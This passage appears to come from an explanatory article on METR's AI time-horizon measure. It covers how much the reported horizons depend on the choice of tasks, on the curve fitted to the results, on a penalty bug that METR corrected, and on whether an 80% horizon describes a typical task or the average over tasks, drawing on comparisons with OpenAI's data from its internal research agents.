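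A reader's reply to the post gives a way to check the claim that one or two extra successes would raise a horizon significantly. If task lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the 50% time horizon is close to the length of the nth-shortest task, where n is the number of successes. Each additional success then raises the horizon to about the length of the next task.

There are 14 tasks between one and four hours long, a range of two doublings. One extra success therefore raises the estimated time horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and two raise it by about 22%. By this estimate, o3 and GPT-5, at 94 and 138 minutes on TH1.0, were only about four solved tasks apart. This approximation ignores the weighting by task family and keeps the slope of the fitted curve fixed. In METR's fit, an extra success on a very long task can raise the estimate more, because it also makes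 the curve shallower.

By the same argument, the 14 tasks did not decide the results on their own. In this approximation, an extra success moves the horizon by the same amount whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. The 14 tasks determine how many hours each extra success adds to the horizon, but the successes can come from anywhere in the suite. According to the post, good results on tasks of eight hours or more helped Claude Opus 4.5.

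About a month after the post, METR released TH1.1, which added 73 tasks. If the AI models of 2025 had owed their horizons to luck or special training on a few tasks, the additions should have lowered those horizons. Instead, the five horizons METR compared rose by 7 to 55%. This is evidence against the idea that the companies had fitted their AI models to the particular tasks in TH1.0. It doesn't rule out training on the general type of task, because the new tasks also came from HCAST, with the same broad subjects and published descriptions. The comparison of private and public tasks has the same limit, since even private tasks have public topics.

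The author also argues that the horizon adds little to an ordinary percentage score. The author reproduced the exponential trend using only each AI model's average accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. One reader gave the combined scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The nine-point difference between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a threefold increase in horizon, from 94 to 289 minutes.

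A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, accepted much of this. The tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of how long they take people, and scores have risen at a roughly constant rate, so horizons grow exponentially under many different fitted curves. The score and the horizon therefore describe the same results. But the horizon also includes information about how long the tasks take people. If longer tasks really are harder for AI models, a rise in horizon from an hour and a half to almost five hours has a meaning outside the suite that a rise in score from 66% to 75% lacks.

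The author doubted that too, and suspected that the relation held only for the very short SWAA tasks. Another reader recalculated it without them. With all tasks, the average success rate of AI models falls by 7.2 percentage points each time human time doubles. Without SWAA the drop is similar, at 7.6 points, but human time explains 51% of the variation between tasks instead of 83%.

Some of that drop is a statistical effect of looking at a narrower range of lengths. According to a further reply, if all tasks took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation in difficulty, however well it predicted difficulty in general. METR built SWAA partly to widen the range. Still, for tasks longer than about a minute, roughly half of the variation in how hard tasks are for AI models is unrelated to how long they take people, so changing the tasks can change the horizon a lot even when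 their lengths stay the same.

A co-author of the original METR paper also replied, and put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of a list of reasons people overrate the measure. The post is right that the 2025 results were too imprecise to rank AI models released a few months apart. The results on TH1.1 fit poorly with its stronger suggestion that the numbers came from a handful of tasks companies could target.

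### Other kinds of work

All these task changes stay within software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the largest change in an estimated horizon between TH1.0 and TH1.1 was a factor of 2.4. In METR's study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, horizons in mathematics were, according to Kwa, fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an AI model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use.

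Switching to physical tasks can change the estimate just as much. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with 122 minutes on TH1.0. METR still found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels.

For some collections of tasks, a horizon has no clear meaning, because the method only works if AI models succeed less often as tasks take humans longer. In a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, METR researcher Kwa mentions that task length was poorly correlated with difficulty for AI models in some benchmarks the cross-domain study examined. Kwa gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and an AI model's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know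 why.

If success is unrelated to task length, the slope β in METR's equation is zero. The success rate is then the same at every length, so the curve never crosses 50%. A program can still return a time horizon, because random scatter in the data will usually produce a slight slope, but that estimate would depend almost entirely on the scatter.

Another reply uses a pocket calculator to illustrate the problem. People take longer to multiply two numbers when the numbers have more digits. The calculator gets every product right until the result has too many digits to fit, and fails beyond that. Its limit depends on the number of digits in the result, which human time only roughly indicates.

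### Messier tasks and stricter scoring

Even within software, METR's tasks are more clearly specified than most jobs. Real requests are often vague, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result. Kwa notes that none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth conversation with a person, while most human projects that last months depend on working with others.

METR's original study found that AI models did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. When METR later scored each result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, the models' performance dropped substantially. An automatic test may confirm that a program gives the right output, but a colleague would also check whether the code is readable and fits into the rest of the project.

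The slope of the curve determines how much a lower success rate shortens the horizon. At the average slope (β = 0.87), the horizon would halve if messier instructions or stricter scoring reduced success at the old 50% time horizon to 35%. If success dropped to 20%, the horizon would shrink to a fifth of its old value. These reductions are at least as large as the error that the 95% interval usually covers, and they would add to it.

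The bias probably runs in this direction because of how AI companies train their models. They rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check whether the model succeeded, so any task that METR can score automatically resembles the tasks companies train on. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its automatically scored tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard.

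METR has begun to test work that calls for judgement. Its November 2026 update includes the longer and more open-ended tasks of TH2, and also tasks without an automatic check, which Newsroom America describes. In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful. In another, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two such tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon, but they are a reason not to apply the software figures to research that depends on choosing the right question.

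### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can directly observe how their models do on everyday work. OpenAI published a first analysis, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. An AI system examined the tasks that OpenAI's researchers had given to coding agents (AI models that write and run code). It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

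OpenAI's second report under the same main title followed in November, with figures up to October for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI models can do in practice. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He puts Google's 80% horizon at nine minutes, based on a similar chart that the company published. He calculates that horizons on METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

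OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the first figure. The check treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, which are the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale. A curve of METR's form through the two success rates for October has a slope β of 0.66 and crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes.

The match with Naam's number is partly luck. His figure includes an adjustment that this calculation lacks, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in the table. If the success rates were 45% and 36% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 9 minutes, and with 47% and 34% it would be 25 minutes. The 50% horizon varies much less, from about 1.9 to 2.4 hours across all three cases. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's order of magnitude, but not a figure as exact as 16 minutes.

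Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 are weaker because they rest on horizons that METR did not measure. They imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's AI models and six for Google's. Naam projects such values from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks. His rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. With the four hours that he cites for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart, the multiples would be 15 and 27. These may be too low, because later AI models are probably more capable than Claude Mythos Preview.

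The comparison at the 50% level doesn't need this projection. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a work week, or 40 hours, which is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data. Both numbers are rough, and OpenAI's researchers may have used several AI models in October. But every way of making the comparison gives a gap of more than ten times, and the sampling error in METR's intervals is far too small to explain it.

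Part of the gap may come from METR's practice of timing people who are new to a project. Naam cites estimates that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, a task that OpenAI counts as two hours might count as considerably longer on METR's scale. Some of the gap would then come from how the two organizations measure task length, and the AI models would be less far behind than the ratio suggests.

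METR also gives every AI model the same suite of tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose each day what to delegate to their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. But if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder problems, success rates at a given task length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

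Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than expected from METR's chart. That conclusion depends on the success level chosen. Applying the same curve to the March success rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown by a factor of 2.6, to 2.2 hours, while the 80% horizon had grown by less than a third. The curve became shallower because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% values are extrapolations, so they are weak evidence of slow progress, and the 50% values point to fast progress over the same seven months.

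At OpenAI, AI agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

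If monitoring and coding tasks took people equally long, the difference between 79% and 25% would mean horizons about 40 times apart at a slope of 0.66, or 16 times apart at METR's average slope of 0.87. Monitoring tasks may well be shorter, which would reduce the ratio. But a company's overall horizon could still change severalfold if its researchers delegated more monitoring and less coding, even with the same AI models.

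## How much does the number change when a different curve is fitted?

Even with the same tasks and runs, the time horizon depends on which curve METR fits to the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable curves, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models, and many raise the 80% horizons. This is mainly because failures on very easy tasks strongly affect METR's curve.

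### Why failures on easy tasks matter

METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which approaches 100% success quickly as tasks get shorter. With a 50% horizon of nine hours and a slope β of 1, the curve gives a 99.8% chance of success on a one-minute task (odds of 540 to 1), but in practice AI models occasionally fail even trivial tasks.

Failures on very short tasks strongly affect the fit when the curve predicts near-certain success. Each failure adds log(1 − p) to the sum that METR maximises, where p is the predicted success rate. This term is −3.0 if the curve predicted 95% success, −4.6 if it predicted 99% and −6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. If an AI model succeeds in nine of ten runs on such tasks, the ten runs together contribute −6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9%, but only −3.3 if it predicted 90%. A flatter curve therefore fits these runs better. But METR's equation has a single slope,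 so flattening the curve for one-minute tasks also flattens it for ten-hour tasks.

Alexander Barry measured the effect in the March 2026 post for METR by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

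The table compares two curves with roughly these properties.

| Human time | β = 0.6, 50% horizon of 12 hours | β = 1, 50% horizon of 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 1 hour 11 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |

The curves cross at just under six hours, where both give a success rate of 61%. The flatter curve is lower for shorter tasks and higher for longer ones, so its 80% horizon is shorter and its 50% horizon is longer.

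Claude Opus 4.6 was the only AI model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in Barry's test. It had the longest horizon at the time, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, where its failures could have kept the right-hand side of the curve low.

Results on long tasks can distort the short end of the curve in the same way. In the 2026 METR post on the measure's limitations, Kwa points out that an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time. The extra successes flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon even though the model has become no worse at anything. Kwa suggests replacing the logistic curve with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can bend differently at the two ends.

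### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software made the curves too flat for another reason. It should have maximised the weighted sum described earlier, which measures how well the curve matches the results. Instead, it maximised

10 × (weighted sum) − β²

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a fit from following chance patterns in the data. Here it pulled the slope towards zero, where task length makes no difference to success, and METR had no good reason to expect slopes near zero. The software still contains the penalty, but with a factor of 100,000 instead of 10, which makes its effect negligible.

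The mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones. The penalty flattened the curve but applied only to its slope, so the software still fitted the horizon freely. This keeps the curve's weighted average success rate across tasks equal to the observed average. The penalised curve therefore tilts around the middle of the informative data, which may not be where it crosses 50%, so the tilt can move the 50% horizon.

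This invented example has equal numbers of one-hour and eight-hour tasks. The penalty moves their fitted success rates three percentage points closer together without changing the average. The same thing happened in METR's data, but the effect was smaller.

| AI model | Success at 1 and 8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Flattened success rates | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
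| Strong | 90% and 60% | 12.8 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% and 63% | 18.0 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Middling | 70% and 30% | 2.8 hours | 31 minutes | 67% and 33% | 2.8 hours | 22 minutes |
| Weak | 40% and 10% | 37 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 37% and 13% | 27 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

The strong AI model is above 50% at both lengths, so its 50% horizon lies beyond the longest task, where the flattened curve is too high. The weak model's 50% horizon lies below the shortest task, where the flattened curve is too low. The 80% horizon decreases in all three rows, as it generally did in METR's data.

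METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February 2026, eleven days before the correction. Aigazine reported the first published estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate fell by 17% and the upper end of the interval by a third. The 2.5-hour drop is longer than GPT-5's whole horizon on TH1.0, but it is small compared with the interval.

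### Other curves for the same results

After finding one mistake, Barry refitted the results with a range of other methods to see how much the time horizons depended on choices that were not mistakes.

| Method | Idea |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | Use one slope for all AI models and let only their horizons differ |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiply every predicted success rate by 0.995, which leaves room for occasional failures on trivial tasks |
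| Ceiling with related runs | Also treat an AI model's runs at the same task as related, so that eight runs count as about five |
| Cauchy curve | Use a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull curve | Treat failure like death in a survival study, with human time in place of age |
| Least squares | Keep the logistic or Cauchy curve, but minimise the squared errors |
| Monotone spline | Join short pieces into a smooth curve that never rises with task length |
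| Isotonic regression | Take the best-fitting curve that never rises, without assuming a shape |
| Local regression | Fit a separate line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data |
| Rolling average | Average the results on tasks within a factor of two of each length |

The 99.5% ceiling is loosely based on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. The Cauchy curve gives a much higher probability of such failures than the logistic curve does. For example, if an AI model has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the logistic curve gives it about a 1 in 22,000 chance of failing a task that takes a person two seconds, while the Cauchy curve gives it about a 1 in 32 chance.

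Least squares limits the influence of any single result in a different way, because no squared error can exceed 1. If the predicted success rate rises from 95% to 99.9%, the squared error from a failure grows only from 0.90 to almost 1, while METR's logarithmic term more than doubles.

For the Weibull curve, the success rate is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k plays the part of the slope. It behaves much like the logistic curve on short tasks but falls faster on tasks far beyond the horizon.

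The approximate horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 below follow from percentages in the same METR post.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

In this comparison, whether Claude Opus 4.6 has its own slope affects its horizons more than the shape of the curve does. The horizons in the first row imply a slope of about 0.6, and those in the last row imply about 0.84. Replacing the model's own shallow slope with the shared one lowers its 50% horizon by 30% and raises its 80% horizon by more than a third.

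Across recent AI models, the alternative curves lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. They usually changed the results for other models less than those for Claude Opus 4.6. Barry cautions that some fits may contain errors or poor settings, because the aim was to show the range of possible results. The methods agree more closely when the analysis allows for errors in the human times.

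### Which curve predicts best?

A more flexible curve can always fit the existing data more closely, so a close fit alone is a poor test of a curve. Cross-validation fits the curve to part of the data and measures how well it predicts the rest.

Barry hid one task family at a time. For GPT-5, for example, Barry fitted the method to the model's results on all the other families, then used it to predict GPT-5's success on each task in the hidden one. Barry repeated this for every AI model and family, and scored the predictions by both squared error and the logarithmic measure that METR uses for fitting. Hiding whole families matters because some contain near-identical tasks, and if only one of these were hidden, its result could be predicted from the others.

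The shared slope predicted best on both measures. Each AI model's own slope is estimated from only about 230 tasks, many of them far too easy or too hard to be informative, and the resulting chance error apparently outweighs the benefit of the extra flexibility. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic fits predicted almost as well, with little difference between them.

Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, reached a different ranking from Barry's using data on 18 AI models. Gulyas divided the data into five parts and tested the curves on each part after fitting them to the other four. Isotonic regression had an average squared error of 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for METR's logistic curve. Its advantage was smaller on the logarithmic measure, at 0.368 compared with 0.376. If near-identical tasks ended up in different parts, the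 test would have favoured a flexible curve such as isotonic regression. That possibility is a reason to give more weight to Barry's ranking.

Isotonic regression also changes some horizons a lot. Gulyas puts GPT-5 at 1.8 hours, about half of METR's January estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes and just below the lower end of that estimate's interval, 1 hour 57 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changes, at 58 minutes instead of an hour. An isotonic curve has flat steps, so a small change in the data can shift the point where it crosses 50% from one end of a step to the other. Gulyas therefore uses the median curve from many resamples instead of the single best fit.

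Isotonic regression needs more data because it allows the curve a freer shape. Gulyas notes that its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four times. The ordinary bootstrap also fails to give valid intervals for such a curve. Gulyas corrects for this by drawing smaller resamples, which would have about 37 tasks each if the full set had 228.

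### One flexible curve for all AI models

Nguyen and Fithian made the curve more flexible without fitting a new shape for each AI model by assuming that task length affects difficulty in the same way for every model. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also replaced METR's separate fits with a joint one.

Their first fit has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

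with these symbols:

- p is the AI model's success rate on tasks with human time t.
- α is the AI model's ability.
- β is a slope shared by all AI models.
- f is a function that converts human time into difficulty for AI models.

METR's equation is the special case in which difficulty is log t. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline that can bend at four places but never falls, and estimated it from the results of all 26 AI models together. Barry had fitted a separate spline for each AI model, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably why those splines did no better than the shared slope.

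The second fit uses item response theory more fully, treating the AI models as test-takers and the tasks as questions. In this model, known in test theory as a Rasch model, each task has its own difficulty, θ, and the log odds of success are α − βθ.

The second fit then connects difficulty to human time:

θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect makes all tasks in one family harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Both effects average zero, but their spread can change with task length. The fit also treats an AI model's runs at the same task as related. The success curve then averages over the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have. This flattens the curve, which matters most at success levels well above 50%.

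In both fits, the conversion function f is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat because a typical half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a typical two-minute one. METR's curve is a straight line through this range.

### How the new fits performed

Nguyen and Fithian compared both fits with the shared-slope logistic curve, which had already outperformed METR's separate slopes on eleven of their twelve measures. They divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. The twelve measures combine four ways of scoring a prediction with three ways of weighting the tasks.

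Two of the scores are the squared error and the logarithmic measure. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. At the 80% level, each failure on a task shorter than the stated horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. If an AI model succeeds on 80% of tasks at some length, the expected penalty for a task of that length is 0.16 whether the stated horizon is just above or just below it. The expected penalty rises if the horizon is too long, because more failures are penalized, or too short, because more successes are. At the 50% level, both penalties are 0.5. To reduce noise, Nguyen and Fithian averaged these horizon scores over success levels up to five percentage points either side.

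One weighting counts every task equally, another counts every task family equally, and the third is METR's compromise between the two. Using all three guards against a fit that looks good only because it suits a few large families.

Both new curves had better average scores than the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range that includes GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-4 by METR's estimates. Nguyen and Fithian show six AI models in this range whose 50% horizons changed substantially, some to values outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, all three curves are nearly the same.

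For most of the 26 AI models, the comparison is too uncertain to show which curve is better. One curve's advantage appears only when the results for all 26 are combined.

### Equal distances on the chart

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But according to Nguyen and Fithian, the first rise is much easier to achieve, because it lies almost entirely in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

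Suppose that between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty rises at only a fifth of its usual rate with each doubling of human time. An improvement that would lengthen an AI model's horizon by a factor of 1.7 elsewhere would then lengthen it from 2 to 30 minutes, a factor of 15. A small error in estimating an AI model's ability would likewise cause a large error in its horizon in this range.

The horizons estimated with isotonic regression, which assumes no particular curve shape, fit this account. According to Gulyas, the horizon was 3.7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 45 minutes for the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, a twelvefold rise in six and a half months. Four months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached only 58 minutes. These figures come from the same task suite, so they illustrate the account but don't independently confirm it.

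Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots that reveal such problems. The first shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, along with the conversion function. A reference line marks the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. Human time and difficulty are strongly related over the whole suite, but where the function is much flatter than the line, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, task length is a poor predictor of whether an AI model will succeed.

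The second plot shows the success rates of successive AI models on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If length predicts difficulty well, the lines for different lengths stay apart. In the new fit, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together. An AI model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at every length than one with a 4-minute horizon, whereas similar increases in horizon elsewhere on the chart come with larger gains.

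### Does METR's chart measure ability instead?

The ability scores α can track progress without being converted into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the scores from their second fit to match METR's chart, and the rescaled scores reproduced the published horizons of the leading AI models almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The horizons they got by converting the scores into minutes matched METR's less well.

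Under METR's equation with a shared slope, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β. The more flexible fit inverts the conversion function to turn α/β into human time, a step that METR's procedure in effect leaves out. An AI model's ability score depends on its results at all task lengths, so the flat stretch in the conversion function changes the score little, but it can greatly change the conversion into minutes.

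An R² of 0.996 still allows typical differences of 14% between the two sets of values if the horizons have a standard deviation of about three doublings. Nguyen and Fithian also chose the scale that gave the best match. Even so, the result suggests that METR's chart is a good record of ability within this suite, and that its labels in minutes are least reliable between 2 and 30 minutes.

### What better predictions can settle

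The new horizons are fairly well supported for AI models in the flat stretch. These models' success rates visibly follow the bend in the curve, and the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

Cross-validation is an imprecise way to compare curves for Claude Opus 4.6. In Barry's test, METR's curves predicted about equally well with and without the mistaken penalty, but they put this AI model's horizon at about 14.5 hours with the penalty and 12 hours without it. Since the test barely detects this known mistake, it can't settle smaller differences, partly because it averages over many AI models and over tasks of all lengths.

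There is more evidence to help choose between 12 hours and the 8.4 hours from a shared slope. The shared slope predicted best, and Barry's experiment with the easy tasks showed that a few trivial failures can make the model's own slope too shallow. Both results suggest a horizon closer to eight or nine hours than to twelve. Nguyen and Fithian's three curves agree for the strongest AI models, but this adds little evidence because all three assume a shared slope.

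That assumption could fail for the newest AI models. If they improve faster on long tasks than on short ones, their curves really are shallower, and using a slope from older AI models would underestimate their 50% horizons. The curve of success rates from OpenAI's researchers became shallower between March and October 2026, although the tasks differed from month to month.

Cross-validation cannot test predictions for tasks longer than any in the suite. For example, suppose a logistic and a Weibull curve both have a 12-hour horizon and an exponent of 0.6. Their predicted success rates differ by at most seven percentage points for tasks of up to 30 hours, the length of the longest task in TH1.1. For a 120-hour task, the logistic curve predicts 20% success and the Weibull curve 6%.

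Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the nearly straight relation between log human time and difficulty to continue beyond the current tasks. If another flat stretch began at one day, a slight improvement could raise an AI model's horizon from a day to a week. If the relation became steeper, the horizon could stall while the model kept improving. Checks on a straight-line fit would not reveal either change, but plotting difficulty against human time would, once the suite had enough tasks of those lengths.

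## Why is the horizon at 80% success or higher harder to estimate?

An AI model that succeeds half the time is little use for some jobs. Thomas Kwa of METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but Kwa describes them as something of an afterthought, and they are less certain than the 50% horizons.

One reason is that the success curve is steepest at 50%. Around a success rate p, n unrelated tasks give the rate a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the curve falls by βp(1 − p) for each unit of log human time. Dividing the first by the second gives the standard error of the log horizon:

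1/(β√(n p(1 − p)))

An analyst who used only tasks near the horizon would therefore need 1.6 times as many tasks to estimate the 80% horizon as precisely as the 50% horizon, and 25 times as many for the 99% horizon.

### One slope for the whole curve

METR's fit uses results at every task length, so it needs fewer tasks near the 80% point. The 50% horizon and the slope together determine the 80% horizon, so any result that changes the slope also changes the 80% horizon, even one on a task that the AI model nearly always fails.

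This is why, as Kwa warned, better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The table shows how large this effect is in the first section's worked example if the model succeeds in three of ten runs on the 27-hour task instead of one.

| | Original results | Better result on the 27-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 27-hour task | 10% | 30% |
| Fitted slope β | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 50% horizon | 3 hours | 4 hours |
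| 80% horizon | 40 minutes | 31 minutes |

The 80% horizon falls by more than a fifth. Kwa suggested a more flexible curve, which would help, but says METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

In METR's data, the 80% horizons are also more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR removed the public tasks, the 80% horizons generally moved more than the 50% horizons, and many recent AI models did somewhat worse.

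### A typical task or the average over tasks?

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or an average success rate of 80% over all one-hour tasks. Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls the first meaning "typical" and the second "marginal". The second, called the average here, is more useful because someone with a new one-hour task doesn't know whether it is easy or hard.

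In this invented example, a third of the tasks at every length are easy, a third are typical and a third are hard. The AI model's odds of success are ten times as high on an easy task as on a typical one, and a tenth as high on a hard one. The slope β is 1 for each kind of task.

| Human time | Easy | Typical | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 80% | 29% | 69% |
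| 24 minutes | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |

Both definitions give the same 50% horizon of four hours because the easy and hard tasks offset each other at that length. They don't at one hour, which is the typical 80% horizon. Success on the easy tasks can be at most 20 points above the typical 80%, while success on the hard ones is 51 points below it. The average success rate therefore reaches 80% only at 24 minutes.

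### Moss's estimate and METR's replies

Moss estimated the size of this effect from METR's TH1.1 data. The fit uses item response theory, like Nguyen and Fithian's second fit, but gives each task both a difficulty and a discrimination. Difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time, plus or minus a random amount. Discrimination is how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones.

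The estimated spread in difficulty is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. The table compares the three estimates for two AI models. Kwa read Moss's values in the second row off a chart and believed they were for Claude Opus 4.5.

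| AI model | Moss, typical task | METR | Moss, average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 minutes | 42 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Moss had assumed that METR calculates the typical horizon. Kwa replied to Moss's post that METR's method is closer to the average, because the fit includes every run at every task of a given length and never calculates a typical difficulty. Barry, a statistician, agreed and added that even a fit that doesn't model differences in difficulty reflects them in the shape of its curve.

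In the invented example, METR's fit would use only the averages of 50%, 69% and 80%. A curve with a slope of 0.6 passes within about one percentage point of all three, although the slope for each kind of task is 1. This flatter curve gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, which is the average horizon rather than the typical one.

Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's method "typical", but doubted that the method matches the average either, since METR never explicitly averages over task difficulties.

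Barry had also built a Bayesian fit that averages explicitly. He agreed with Moss that the horizon should be defined this way, but his 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. A task listed as one hour that actually takes four will look unusually hard for its length. Moss's fit treats such errors as real differences in difficulty, and a larger spread in difficulty lowers the average 80% horizon. Barry treated these tasks separately and defined his horizons only for tasks on which people had been timed.

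Moss thought this explanation plausible. The original post had already warned that it treated human times as exact, and predicted that allowing for errors in those times would shrink the gap between typical and average.

A simple calculation also suggests that the spread in difficulty can't account for all of Moss's gap. The gap would be widest if an AI model always solved tasks below a certain difficulty and always failed harder ones. In that case, with normally distributed difficulties and the estimated spread, the typical 80% horizon would be 3.7 times the average one. The ratio in the table is more than 20. Differences in discrimination may account for some of the rest, because even a strong AI model's success rate rises only slowly on tasks that discriminate poorly.

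### Why Barry's other curves point the other way

The alternative curves that Barry tried for METR, which raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, also describe average success. They change the estimate mainly by reducing the influence of failures on trivial tasks, whereas Moss's fit reconstructs the average from an assumed distribution of task difficulties. Moss's result therefore depends on how well that distribution describes the very hard tasks.

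Local regression, one of Barry's methods, is a fairly direct check because it doesn't assume any distribution of difficulties. Based on the percentages METR published, this method gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with 70 minutes from METR's own curve. If METR's curve overstated average success as badly as Moss suggested, local regression should have given a much shorter horizon.

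The evidence therefore favours METR's replies on the size of the 80% horizon within its task suite. METR's figures may be up to two times too short, but they are unlikely to be ten times too long. Moss's definition is still useful because it explains why an AI model can fail a short but hard task even when its 80% horizon is much longer than the task.

### Ord's half-life

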